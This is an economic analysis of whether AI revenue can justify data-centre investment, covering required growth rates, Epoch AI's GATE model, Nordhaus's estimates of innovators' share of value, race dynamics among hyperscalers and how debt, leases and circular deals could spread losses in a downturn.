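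Revenue also overlaps when Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Claude to their own customers. Suppose a customer pays Amazon $100 for Claude, and Amazon keeps $20 and passes $80 to Anthropic. Anthropic can report either $100 of revenue and a $20 selling cost or just $80 of revenue, depending on whether accounting rules treat Anthropic or Amazon as the seller.

In *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Futurum Group expected regulators and investors to examine this choice closely. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*, OpenAI and Anthropic have historically calculated revenue differently, so Anthropic's $7 billion third-quarter lead is approximate.

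The labs' combined run rate is about $131 billion. Adding roughly $20 billion for other cloud customers gives about $150 billion a year. The true figure is higher, because this total leaves out Google's own AI sales, most Chinese companies and any extra advertising that Meta sells because AI improves its targeting, but the companies do not publish enough data to add those amounts reliably.

### The $600 billion question

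David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, made an early comparison of AI spending and revenue in June 2024. He started with Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which he expected to reach about $150 billion a year. He doubled it to cover buildings, energy and other costs, then doubled it again so that the companies renting the chips would earn a 50% gross margin. By this calculation, AI would need to bring in $600 billion a year to justify the spending.

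Material Tech's *Data Centers the Canary in the AI Hype Coalmine* describes the $600 billion as a gap, but that figure was Cahn's estimate of the revenue required, and he put the gap at about $500 billion. His method compares a year's purchases with a year's revenue, although chips earn money for several years. Spread over five years, $600 billion is $120 billion a year.

By that measure, customers in late 2026 were paying about enough each year to cover the chips bought in 2024. But Lee and Greenbaum's figures imply about $370 billion of spending on Nvidia's products in 2026 alone, which by Cahn's method would require about $1.5 trillion in annual revenue. Cahn was right that revenue was far behind investment, but the gap was a poor predictor of when investors would lose patience.

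### How fast revenue would have to grow

A one-gigawatt site needs $10.1 billion a year in revenue if its chips last five years. The lab renting it has other costs too, so at Ashika's ratio of $1.25 to $1, the lab's customers must pay about $12.5 billion a year. That sum already includes the cloud provider's share.

Goldman Sachs estimates that AI investment from 2022 to the end of 2026 will total $1.8 trillion. At $41 billion per gigawatt, that is equivalent to 44 gigawatts and requires about $550 billion a year in revenue from customers. The bank projects the same amount of investment again in 2027, which would double the requirement to $1.1 trillion a year. Van Nieuwerburgh expects companies to complete 183 gigawatts in the US by 2032, which would require $2.3 trillion a year. The Business Times cites a similar estimate of $2.5 trillion a year to cover current and planned investment.

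The table shows how long revenue would take to reach each level from $150 billion.

| Growth in revenue | $550 billion | $1.1 trillion | $2.3 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43% a year | 3.6 years | 5.6 years | 7.6 years |
| 55% a year | 3.0 years | 4.5 years | 6.2 years |
| 100% a year | 1.9 years | 2.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 47% a quarter | 10 months | 16 months | 21 months |

In *The 4 Trillion Dollar AI Data Center Debt Wave*, Tunguz calculates that revenue would have to grow 55% a year for five years to rise from $150 billion to $1.35 trillion. Tunguz puts the recent growth of Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, at 43%. Amazon's cloud business is growing at 37% and Google's at 82%, though these rates include services unrelated to AI.

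Revenue would have to grow about 58% a year for six years to support Van Nieuwerburgh's 183 gigawatts by the end of 2032. It would have to grow 2.7-fold a year for two years to support, by the end of 2028, all investment made up to the end of 2027. The labs' revenue grew faster than either rate in the third quarter, at a pace that would more than quadruple it in a year.

Keeping up that growth is much harder than achieving it once. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from over 140% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and OpenAI's run rate may have stalled in the autumn. The labs have also grown by selling mainly to programmers and other early users. Tunguz puts the enterprise software market at about $1.4 trillion, so revenue of $2.3 trillion would have to come partly from money companies now spend on wages. Falling prices would make the target harder to reach unless customers bought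 much more.

A three-year chip life would raise all three requirements by about 40%. At 55% annual growth, meeting them would take only nine months longer. Using Anthropic's third-quarter cost mix instead of Ashika's ratio has a similar effect. The outcome for the industry as a whole therefore depends more on how long rapid growth lasts than on the exact chip life.

Even if annual revenue reached the required level, the first investors might not be repaid. Suppose nobody built any more data centres, the existing ones could earn at most $550 billion a year, and revenue grew 55% a year until it reached that limit. Annual revenue would be high enough by the third year. But the present value of total revenue over the chips' five-year life would still be about a fifth too low, because later revenue would not make up for the early shortfall.

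## Whether society and investors gain from the same spending

Revenue from AI can be much less than what AI is worth to customers. If a company pays $100 for AI to do work that would otherwise have cost it $1,000, it gains $900, while the seller has only the $100 to cover all its costs. AI investment can therefore be worthwhile for society even if investors lose money.

Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, thinks AI investment will bring long-term gains but that much of today's capital will "probably be lost", according to eWeek's *Sundar Pichai Discusses AI Bubble Dangers*. Microsoft's Satya Nadella treats society's gains and investors' returns as one question. He said in January 2026 that AI will not be a bubble if its benefits spread well beyond technology companies, according to Kiplinger's *What Tech Leaders Have Said About an AI Bubble*. Society would gain in that case, but shareholders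 could still lose if the benefits spread through prices too low to pay for the data centres.

### Epoch AI's model of the gain to society

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, is one of the most detailed attempts to work out how much AI investment would be worthwhile for society. It simulates a planner who divides the world's output between consumption and investment to make households as well off as possible over the long run. The planner can invest in chips and data centres, in research on better chips or algorithms, or in ordinary capital such as factories.

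Investment first increases effective compute. Better chip designs improve only newly made chips, while better algorithms get more out of every chip already installed. Building very quickly costs more per chip than building gradually.

Effective compute then automates tasks. The technical paper, also called *GATE* (2025), ranks all the work in the economy by how much training compute AI needs to do it. Once compute passes a threshold, the model uses this rule:

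share of tasks automated = s + (1 − s) × (tenfold increases so far ÷ tenfold increases needed)

Here s is the share of tasks that machines could already do at the threshold. If s is 10% and full automation needs six tenfold increases in compute, each increase automates another 15% of all tasks.

The planner uses the remaining compute to run "digital workers" on the automated tasks, which raises output. The tasks left to people limit this increase, because one kind of work cannot easily replace another. With GATE's default settings, unlimited digital workers on a share f of tasks would still multiply the economy's total labour input by (1 − f)^(−2.54) if people moved to the remaining tasks. Automating half of all tasks would raise labour input 5.8-fold, or 2.9-fold if nobody could change jobs. The planner then invests part of the extra output in more compute, and the cycle repeats.

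### How much the planner would invest

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that, under the GATE model's default settings, the optimal investment in AI in 2025 is about $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. Goldman Sachs estimates actual AI investment in 2026 at $1.1 trillion. The optimal figure is so high because the world's workers are paid about $50 trillion a year, so automating their work sooner would be extremely valuable.

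Potlogea and Ho tested two reasons real investors might be more cautious. Companies that pay for research do not receive all of its benefits, so in one test the planner valued each dollar of research at ten cents. This barely changed the initial investment. They then added uncertainty, with a 50% chance that automation would never go beyond 30% of tasks. With both changes, initial investment fell to about 15% of world output. That is still about $16 trillion, or 14 times the actual figure for 2026.

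The adjustment for research does not apply to spending on chips and data centres, which may be why it made so little difference. GATE also has no market prices, so it cannot show whether competition would push the price of computing below its cost.

### How far to trust the result

GATE's planner knows far more than any investor. In the default version, the planner knows exactly how much automation each amount of compute will allow. In the uncertain version, the planner doesn't know this at first, but full automation is still possible in every simulation. None of the simulations covers a case where the world spends 15% of its output on AI and automation stops at 30% of tasks.

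GATE assumes a link between compute and automation, but nobody knows how much compute full automation would take. The model also leaves out data, although labs may run short of training text, and data about physical work is expensive to collect. It assumes that software alone can replace people in every task, but many tasks also need robots. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI and recommended publication, adds that how people and AI work together will change as AI improves, which could alter many of the results.

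Other omissions make the model too cautious. It ignores AI's effect on research outside AI and the possibility that AI software could rapidly improve itself on existing chips. But the default simulation has the world economy growing 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. Epoch AI says the model's numbers are much less reliable than its general lessons.

The $25 trillion figure is therefore a poor guide to how much the world should spend. The model is more useful for showing how much depends on whether compute can automate most work. If reaching full automation a year sooner were worth $50 trillion, spending $1.1 trillion to try to achieve that would be worthwhile with even a 2.2% chance of success.

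Suppose instead that Acemoglu's estimate of a 0.66% productivity gain is right and applies to the whole world. AI would then add about $0.7 trillion to annual output after ten years. The previous section estimated that customers would have to pay $1.1 trillion a year to support the investment made by the end of 2027. In that case, both society and investors would lose.

GATE also measures welfare only by consumption, so it leaves out the harm AI could do. Golub mentions out-of-control weapons and biological hazards, and political instability. Because companies do not bear all of these risks themselves, he does not think it is obvious that they invest too little in AI research, and he thinks slowing down may be better for society.

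### How much innovators usually keep

The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in US business kept only about 2.2% of the value they created between 1948 and 2001, according to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004). Most of the rest went to customers through lower prices. He estimated that innovators keep 7% of the value in the first year, and that their profits then shrink by 20% a year as patents expire, rivals copy the idea or better products appear.

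Suppose an innovation is worth $100 a year to society indefinitely. The innovator keeps $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and $4.48 in the third. Over ten years, that comes to $31 out of $1,000. If we include all later years and discount at about 9% a year, the innovator's share is 2.2%.

That 2.2% is profit on top of a normal return on capital. A company could cover its costs, pay its shareholders a fair return and still leave almost all the value to its customers. Nordhaus's estimate therefore does not imply that AI investors will lose money, unless they paid a price based on expecting a much larger share.

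He thought investors might have made this mistake in the 1990s. The value of computing, software and telecommunications companies rose by nearly $6 trillion between 1995 and 2000. In his example, that increase made sense if the companies could keep 90% of the value of their innovations. At the historical rate, those innovations would have added only $400 billion to the companies' value.

A similar calculation shows how much value AI would have to create to justify AI companies' share prices. Anthropic's share offering valued the company at $1.4 trillion. If all of that represented extra profit and Anthropic kept 2.2% of the value it created, its technology would have to be worth about $64 trillion to society in present value, more than half of a year's world output. That would be plausible in an economy like GATE's, but if the gains were as small as Acemoglu expects, Anthropic would have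 to keep far more than the usual 2.2%.

In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, Nordhaus (2005) again found that innovators keep only a tiny fraction of the value they create, but his average covers half a century of very different industries. Drug companies keep much more because patents protect clearly defined products, while nobody can own the knowledge behind a weather forecast. AI falls between these cases. A lab can keep its models' parameters secret, and a rival needs expensive chips to compete. But information is expensive to produce and cheap to copy, which is one reason Nordhaus thought software companies would keep less than average.

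### How the value reaches customers instead

The price of a fixed capability can fall quickly. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, as in the estimate Pueyo cites, and competition forces labs to pass the whole saving on to customers. A task that costs $1 today would cost 35 cents in a year and 13 cents in two. To keep its revenue from such tasks steady, a lab would have to sell 2.8 times as many each year as the year before.

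The price a lab can charge for each model soon starts to fall. Labs can make up for this by selling better models for harder work, but they have to keep paying to develop them.

Open-weight models speed up the decline because many companies can offer the same model, and competition pushes its price towards the cost of running it. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) concludes that training large models gives a lab no lasting advantage. It compares GPT-4.5, which cost roughly $500 million to train, with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model that matched OpenAI's o1 at a reported cost of under $6 million. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because DeepSeek's figure leaves out the research and experiments before the final training run.

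Grogan's forecast has also done badly so far. In March 2026, he declared that the era of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that labs sell, was over. Anthropic's revenue then more than tripled in two quarters.

Open-weight competition hurts the leading lab most when its lead is short. Suppose a lab spends $6 billion developing a model and can charge a premium only until an open-weight model catches up. To cover the development cost, the premium has to bring in $1 billion a month if the lead lasts six months, or $2 billion a month if it lasts three. Moonshot's K3 results suggest that the lead is already small on common benchmarks.

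Customers can also switch models or threaten to. Large cloud providers sell models from several labs, so a customer can often change models without changing suppliers. Switching is harder for a company that has built its procedures and security checks around one model, but buyers as large as Anthropic's top two customers can demand a discount without switching.

Cheap models mainly hurt the labs. The owner of a data centre can rent its chips to whoever runs the most popular model, and low prices may increase total demand for computing. Chip owners lose money if the industry builds too much capacity. Compute would then become cheaper, which would help the labs except where they had already agreed to pay the old prices.

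### Why companies may overspend in a race

Executives have explained why they keep spending despite these risks. On Alphabet's July 2024 earnings call, Sundar Pichai said the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than that of overinvesting, NBC DFW reported. In September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said it would be unfortunate if Meta misspent "a couple hundred billion dollars". *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble* (Lazarus, 2025) reports that he thought it would be worse to prepare for superintelligence (AI that outperforms people) in five years and see it arrive in three.

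In October 2026, Alphabet's president, Ruth Porat, made a similar case for investing early: "By the time you need it, it's too late" (quoted in Lake, 2026, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei has acknowledged that competition pressures companies to take more risk, according to Kiplinger.

Underinvesting can be the greater risk for each company even if all of them would be better off spending less. A standard model of contests, which the economist Gordon Tullock published in 1980, shows why. Suppose four companies compete for a dominant position worth $1 trillion, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. With n companies and a prize of V, no company can do better by changing its budget alone when each spends:

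V × (n − 1) ÷ n²

In this example, that is $187.5 billion each, or $750 billion in total. The total is close to what the four largest hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026, but only because of the size chosen for the hypothetical prize.

| What the companies do | Budget of a company that does this | Its expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| All four spend the full amount | $187.5 billion | $62.5 billion |
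| One company halves its budget alone | $93.8 billion | $49.1 billion |
| All four halve their budgets | $93.8 billion | $156.3 billion |

If only one of the four companies halves its budget, its chance of winning falls from 25% to 14%. If all four halve their budgets, each still has a 25% chance, and together they save $375 billion. But each would then be tempted to spend more than the others, and an agreement to prevent this might break competition law.

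Three of the four companies lose everything they spent, even though the race was a reasonable bet for each of them. The group still makes money if the prize is as large as expected. But if open-weight models reduced the prize's value to $500 billion after the companies had spent their budgets, the group would lose $250 billion.

Golub raises the same possibility in his review of GATE. Companies may overinvest in markets where the winner takes nearly everything, because they hope to earn monopoly profits later. For society, this could offset companies' usual tendency to underinvest in research that mostly benefits others. Some of the extra spending also gives customers more capacity and lower prices, but some of it duplicates other companies' research.

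### What could protect profits

The industry's main answer to the charge of overbuilding is that computing capacity is scarce. Jefferies has warned that the boom will most likely destroy a massive amount of US capital, although Brent Thill, who works there, defends the spending. Porat replied to the warning that Alphabet was short of capacity (Shontell, 2026, *Alphabet’s chief investment officer responds to Jefferies warning*).

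Recent sales support her view. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens*. Asianet Newsable's *Big Tech Capex Scorecard* reports that Amazon's rose 39% to $46 billion and that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, saw a "clear line of sight to attractive financial returns". Both companies spent more cash than they took in that quarter, but that is normal during heavy construction and is weak evidence of the eventual return.

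Prices for computing capacity could fall later even though demand is strong today. Alphabet and Amazon both plan to spend much more in 2027, and the new construction could end the shortage that makes their existing capacity profitable. Rents for H100 chips had already fallen sharply by 2025. Shortages also mainly benefit whoever owns the scarcest input. Nvidia earns very high margins, while Alphabet expects its margins to fall because it has to rent computing capacity from others.

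A lasting lead would protect the labs better. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lab could keep its best systems for internal use and stay ahead of competitors that copy its public models. The evidence so far suggests that AI's contribution to AI research is still too weak to keep accelerating progress on its own, but a lab might extend its lead even before it becomes strong enough to do so.

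A slightly better model can be worth a much higher price if mistakes are expensive. Suppose the best model costs $1 per task and succeeds 95% of the time, while an open-weight model costs 30 cents and succeeds 90% of the time. If each failure costs $50 in staff time, the best model saves an average of $2.50 per task for an extra 70 cents. The open-weight model is better value only if a failure costs less than $14. Labs could therefore keep high margins on difficult work while losing most simple work to cheaper models.

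### A data centre that benefits everyone except its owners

The one-gigawatt site from the previous section shows how AI can create large value while its funders lose money. Suppose one company builds the site, develops the model and sells the service, its only costs are those of the site, and its chips last five years. To earn a 10% return, the company needs revenue of $10.1 billion a year over those five years, which has a present value of $38 billion.

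In the first year, customers buy 10 billion tasks at $1 each, and each task saves them an average of $2 in other costs. Better software then doubles the number of tasks the site can do each year, while competition cuts the price by 60% a year. As the price falls, customers use the extra tasks for less valuable work. In the table, these extra tasks are assumed to be worth, on average, halfway between the old price and the new one.

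| Year | Tasks | Price per task | Revenue | Value to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 billion | $1.00 | $10.0 billion | $20.0 billion |
| 2 | 20 billion | $0.40 | $8.0 billion | $27.0 billion |
| 3 | 40 billion | $0.16 | $6.4 billion | $32.6 billion |
| 4 | 80 billion | $0.064 | $5.1 billion | $37.1 billion |
| 5 | 160 billion | $0.026 | $4.1 billion | $40.7 billion |

In present value, customers receive $116 billion of benefits and pay $27 billion for them, so they gain $89 billion. The owners lose $12 billion, which leaves society $77 billion better off. The owners collect 23% of the value the site creates, but need 33% to cover their costs and earn a 10% return. If much of the customers' saving comes from cutting jobs, the gain to society also depends on whether the displaced workers find other useful work.

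The site would stay open despite the loss because, even in the fifth year, its revenue is more than three times its running costs. Trains similarly kept running after railway investors had lost their money.

The owners' loss depends on prices falling faster than software improves. If the price fell by 50% a year, offsetting the doubling in tasks, revenue would stay at $10 billion a year and the owners would almost break even. If it fell by 60% a year, they would have to start at $1.44 per task and lose no customers to break even.

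## How the build-out is financed and how losses would spread

The owner of a loss-making data centre has often paid for only part of it. Lenders, landlords and chip suppliers may have provided the rest, and their contracts determine who loses money first. If borrowers cannot pay, lenders may cut off credit to companies that have nothing to do with AI.

### From cash flow to borrowed money

In October 2025, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), said that equity rather than debt was paying for most of the AI boom, according to Realtid's *IMF*, a Swedish news article. He concluded that a correction did not have to spread through the financial system. A year later, the IMF wrote that the hyperscalers' free cash flow, the cash left after investment, was "rapidly declining", leaving "debt financing increasingly necessary", as quoted in Common Dreams'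 *IMF Warns of Debt-Fueled AI Spending*.

A box in the IMF's April 2026 *Global Financial Stability Report* shows where Morgan Stanley expected the money for data centres to come from up to 2028. The last column shows who would lose money under each arrangement.

| Source of money | Amount | Who loses if demand disappoints |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' own cash | $1.4 trillion | The hyperscalers' shareholders |
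| Private credit | $800 billion | The borrower's owners, then investors in the lending funds |
| Private equity, venture capital and sovereign funds | $350 billion | Those investors |
| Corporate bonds | $200 billion | The issuer's shareholders, then its bondholders |
| Securitised debt | $150 billion | The data centre's owners, then holders of the riskiest securities |

The $2.9 trillion total is probably much too low, because the estimates date from July 2025 and leave out investment in power. Goldman Sachs now projects the same amount of AI investment for 2026 and 2027 alone.

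A hyperscaler that issues a bond has to repay it even if its AI data centres earn nothing. It can do so with income from its advertising or software business, which protects bondholders and leaves shareholders with the loss. Hyperscalers' share of the world's investment-grade bond issues, which rating agencies consider relatively safe, rose from less than 1% in 2024 to 10% by October 2026, according to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*.

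Private credit funds lend their clients' money directly to companies. S&P puts the industry's assets under management at $1.6 trillion, according to BriefGlance's *S&P Warns of AI Debt and Private Credit Risks in 2026 Outlook* (2026), so the $800 billion in the table equals half of that. Pension funds and insurers are among the investors who would bear the losses. The IMF cites research from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) showing that the average fund's exposure to AI is still modest, although total lending to the sector has grown rapidly. Some funds were already under strain for other reasons. By spring 2026, Blue Owl, Ares, Apollo, Blackstone and KKR had all limited withdrawals from private credit funds, according to The New Arab's *imf warns middle east war driving financial stability risks*.

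Securitisation turns rents or loan payments from data centres into bonds. It remains small, with $46 billion issued since 2018. Banks mostly lend during construction and expect a longer-term lender to repay them when the site opens. If no such lender appears, the banks are left with the loans.

### Leases and special-purpose companies

A special-purpose company owns a single project. It borrows money to build a data centre and leases it to a tenant. This arrangement can keep most of the debt off the tenant's balance sheet. Meta owns 20% of its projects in Louisiana and Texas, which together cost $41 billion. If they turned out to be worth half that, Meta would lose $4.1 billion, and its partners and their lenders would lose $16.4 billion.

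The lease can change how risk is split between the tenant and the owners. A tenant that has promised to pay rent for 20 years bears most of the risk, while one that can leave after five years leaves most of it with the owners. A company that appeared to have avoided a loss can also end up bearing it if it has given a guarantee.

Anthropic has arranged a similar lease for chips and networking equipment from Broadcom, worth a reported $63 billion. According to IBTimes UK's *Steve Eisman Warns AI Spending Could Fall 30%*, Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley will arrange the senior debt, and Blackstone has committed junior financing. Senior lenders have the first claim on any money recovered. Suppose they provided $50 billion and junior lenders $13 billion, and Anthropic defaulted before making any payments. If the equipment then sold for $40 billion, the junior lenders would lose everything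 and the senior lenders would lose a fifth of their money. The banks may not hold all the debt they arrange, because banks often sell much of it to other investors.

Estimates of what the hyperscalers owe depend on what an analyst includes. In April, the IMF put the debt of ten hyperscalers, three of them Chinese, at $800 billion. In October, the investment analyst Bret Jensen counted over $1.3 trillion for just five American companies, plus roughly $3 trillion off their balance sheets, according to Common Dreams. The $3 trillion probably includes future rent and purchases as well as borrowing, so treating it all as debt would be misleading.

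### Following the money between Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI is the best-documented case of circular financing. Microsoft invested over $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023 (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*), and OpenAI buys cloud computing from Microsoft.

Microsoft receives OpenAI shares for each dollar of that investment. When OpenAI spends the dollar on computing from Microsoft, Microsoft books a dollar of revenue. If providing the computing costs Microsoft 60 cents, it reports a 40-cent profit on the sale. But it has received no outside money, and it has 60 cents less cash than it started with. Whether it made a good deal depends on what its OpenAI shares turn out to be worth.

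Microsoft's original $13 billion investment now accounts for little of its revenue from OpenAI. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate $13 billion would last about four months. OpenAI's customers covered just under half of its costs in that quarter, and investors other than Microsoft have to cover most of the rest. If those investors stopped, Microsoft would lose revenue and its OpenAI shares would fall in value at the same time. It might also have to find new tenants for data centres it had built for OpenAI.

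The IMF examined 14 such transactions since 2023, which involved about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion in future revenue (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026, *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*). The equity would pay for only about a fifth of the promised purchases. About $320 billion of the debt is connected with the companies that received the investments, according to Financial Express' *$650 bn in debt, $1.4 tn in future revenue*. Wu warned of a "triple whammy" from these deals (Stan, 2026, *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*).

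Nvidia denies that it finances its own sales. According to IBTimes UK, the company says that its investments are strategic and that customers buy its products through normal commercial arrangements. Both statements can be true even if a customer could not have afforded the chips without Nvidia's money.

### Signed contracts and letters of intent

Announced deals also differ in how firmly they bind the companies. Anthropic has signed commitments to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft regardless of how much computing it uses. When Nvidia and OpenAI announced in September 2025 that Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion, they had signed only a letter of intent, which describes a deal the companies hope to make and usually lets either side withdraw.

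The investor Steve Eisman estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed about $2 trillion to computing, according to IBTimes UK. Adding OpenAI's reserved capacity to the commitments in Anthropic's filing gives about $1.65 trillion. The gap could come from looser agreements or from contracts that one count omits.

A signed contract is worth only what the customer can pay. If a lab runs out of money, its supplier may recover little of the money promised under a contract that runs until 2045. A letter of intent can also cause losses if a supplier builds a factory expecting a final contract. Investors also react before the final contract is signed. The IMF found that the market value of suppliers such as Nvidia and Oracle rose sharply after they announced deals with AI labs in 2025.

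### How a downturn would spread

Suppose a neocloud wants to build the $41 billion, one-gigawatt site described earlier, but lenders begin to doubt that customers will rent it. CoreWeave's 2031 bonds yielded almost 18% in late November 2026. If investors required an 18% return on the whole site instead of 10%, it would have to earn $12.6 billion a year instead of $10.1 billion, and the neocloud would probably postpone construction.

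A closed bond market would not by itself stop most of the hyperscalers' construction. In the latest quarter, the five largest together spent $31.8 billion more on capital investment than their operations generated in cash. They could have closed that gap by investing 14% less, which would still have been 88% more than a year earlier. This calculation leaves out dividends and share buybacks, and some companies would have had to cut much more than others.

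The neocloud's delay cancels an order for about 333,000 accelerators. If Nvidia was due to receive 75% of the site's $28 billion equipment budget, it loses $21 billion of revenue and, at its 75% gross margin, about $16 billion of gross profit. Its suppliers in Taiwan and Korea also lose orders. Nvidia then has less money to invest in other neoclouds. This circular financing had helped its sales grow, so having less of it makes sales fall faster.

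A hyperscaler short of capacity might take the cancelled chips, or the whole site. Nvidia would then lose little, and the losses might not spread beyond the neocloud's shareholders and lenders. Alphabet said in autumn 2026 that it was short of capacity, so it would be a plausible buyer if demand for its own services stayed strong.

If nobody stepped in and demand stayed weak, rents for existing chips would fall. Suppose another neocloud has borrowed $20 billion against chips worth $28 billion. If the chips lost 30% of their value, they would be worth $19.6 billion, less than the loan. The lender may then demand more collateral or seize the chips and sell them. Selling them would push down the value of everyone else's chips.

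The newest data centres would be in the most trouble because their owners still have to pay for the hardware. Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, measures the cost of running models by how much data a chip moves from its memory. A company that bought new chips in 2026 needs about 17.4 cents per petabyte (a million gigabytes) to cover its costs, while the owner of older, paid-off H100s needs only 5.4 cents. At prices in between, the older chips bring in cash while the new ones lose money.

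Lenders that have lost money tend to lend less to everyone. Vamvakidis and Wu point out that private lending funds have also promised companies credit on demand. If many companies drew on that credit at once, the funds could run short of cash and refuse other customers. Banks would lose money too because they lend to the funds. Borrowing would then become more expensive again, including for neoclouds that had been financially sound at the start.

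Falling share prices can force sales in the same way. Realtid reports that hedge funds' gross share positions and borrowing against shares have grown since 2024 from 10% to about 15% of advanced economies' GDP. In July 2026, the hedge fund Situational Awareness lost money on concentrated AI positions it had bought with borrowed money. Its lenders demanded more collateral, and it had to sell.

### How long the hyperscalers could hold the line

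The hyperscalers' ability to stop a downturn depends partly on how quickly their equipment loses value. A second box in the IMF's April report examines this with figures from ten companies. Their property and equipment equals 46% of annual revenue, and their accounts imply an average useful life of about seven years. Depreciation therefore costs them about 6.6 cents per dollar of revenue. With a three-year life, it would cost 15.3 cents, lowering their operating margin by almost nine percentage points. The IMF's more detailed calculation gives slightly more than nine.

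If the companies borrowed to replace the equipment sooner, their debt would rise from $800 billion to more than $1 trillion. The IMF estimates that the cost of insuring that debt against default would rise by about 0.6 percentage points, with a range of 0.2 to 1.6 points. The scenario is harsh because it applies the three-year life to buildings as well as chips. Even so, the companies would remain profitable on average. Their operating profit would disappear only if they also owned much more equipment, worth a full year's revenue.

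The hyperscalers' cash flow also depends on AI more than it appears to, because OpenAI and Anthropic provide part of it. Microsoft would lose about 11% of its revenue if OpenAI stopped paying. A company that can afford to keep investing may also choose not to. Most fund managers do not want higher capital spending, and Eisman expects slower investment to improve the large cloud providers' cash flow by the end of 2027. A hyperscaler could protect its own shareholders by cutting orders, but that would spread the downturn to its suppliers.

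### Official assessments

The IMF has become more worried about AI over the past year. In April 2026, it judged that the effect of an AI slowdown on financial stability "appears modest currently". By October, it listed an AI-driven correction as one of three main risks, alongside rising government bond yields and cyberattacks.

In the IMF's October scenario, weaker AI investment and profits lower world GDP by 0.4%, investment by 1.3% and consumption by 0.6% by 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI sector wipeout risks global financial contagion, IMF report warns*. These losses are significant but far smaller than those of a major financial crisis. The IMF also says debt could make the shock worse.

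The IMF also tested banks against a downturn that combined an AI slowdown with stress in bond markets. Most kept enough capital, but banks holding 22% of global banking assets ended with weak capital levels, up from 18% in the 2025 test, according to MyJoyOnline's *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*. Because the test combined several shocks, it does not show how many of these banks an AI correction alone would weaken. Vamvakidis and Wu recommend limiting bank lending to AI companies and private credit, and requiring extra capital against those loans.

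The Bank of England raised similar concerns in its July 2026 stability report, citing more borrowing in share markets and more bonds from the largest AI companies, according to Realtid. In its 2026 annual report, the BIS calculated that the five largest US hyperscalers would invest more than $1 trillion in AI over 2025 and 2026, according to AskFuzz's *bis warns of global risks from debt ai boom*. That spending was growing faster than their earnings and free cash flow. The BIS also warned of cascading defaults if optimism faded, according to AskFuzz's *bis calls stablecoins etf like warns of fx risk*.

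These institutions agree that debt has made a correction more dangerous than it would have been in 2025, but none of them is predicting a crisis. The IMF's stress test suggests that most banks could survive a correction.

### What a cut would do to the US economy

Building data centres adds to a country's GDP only to the extent that people and companies there do the work. Statisticians count a server as investment when a company buys it, then subtract its price if it was imported. A $100 server imported from Taiwan therefore adds nothing to US GDP on delivery, although the value of its American chip design can be counted elsewhere in the accounts.

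Asian factories make most of the chips for AI and assemble many of the servers, so imports offset part of what AI investment adds to US GDP. US investment in computers and related equipment grew at annual rates of 104%, 62% and 46% in the first three quarters of 2025. Carpinelli and colleagues found that technology investment gave demand an exceptional boost, but that it contributed less to GDP once they subtracted imports. The IMF estimates that higher technology spending added about 0.3 percentage points to annual US growth over the same three quarters.

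A rough calculation gives a similar figure for 2026. Goldman Sachs puts US AI investment at $581 billion, or 1.8% of GDP. If it grew by 78%, as planned spending by the four largest hyperscalers did, the increase was about $255 billion, or 0.8% of GDP. About 65% of AI spending goes on computing equipment. If three-quarters of that equipment is imported, imports make up about half of AI spending. Subtracting them leaves a contribution to growth of about 0.4 percentage points.

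Growth depends on how much investment changes, so AI's contribution disappears as soon as spending levels off. The table assumes the rest of the economy grows 1.6% a year.

| AI investment in the following year | Direct effect before imports | Direct effect after imports | US growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by another $255 billion | +0.8 points | +0.4 points | 2.0% |
| Stays level | 0 | 0 | 1.6% |
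| Falls by 30% | −0.5 points | −0.3 points | 1.3% |
| Stops completely | −1.8 points | −0.9 points | 0.7% |

Eisman attributes at least half of US growth to AI spending and says a complete halt in that spending would immediately cause a recession. On these figures, AI's direct share of growth is closer to a fifth, and the economy would still grow slowly if a halt were the only shock. Exporters in Taiwan, Korea and Mexico would bear much of the loss.

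Lower share prices could do more damage than lower investment. Suppose American households lost $15 trillion on their shares and spent three cents less for every dollar lost. They would cut spending by $450 billion, or 1.4% of GDP. Combined with a 30% fall in AI investment, that would bring growth to about zero, even before lenders cut credit to other businesses. Households would probably spread the cut over more than a year, which would make the downturn shallower but longer.

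Finished data centres would make a downturn milder. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that services from new AI data centres could add about as much to GDP over the following quarters as the investment had. Their estimate depends on high use and on prices at the time it was made, and a downturn that began with weak demand would lower both.

### Whether China is less exposed

Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that China would withstand a crash better than the United States. China's AI companies draw on state investment and subsidies as well as private capital, and they concentrate on cheaper models and practical uses. The article gives no figures for this funding. It also assumed that language models were reaching a plateau, which the results of 2026 contradict, but the funding argument does not depend on that assumption.

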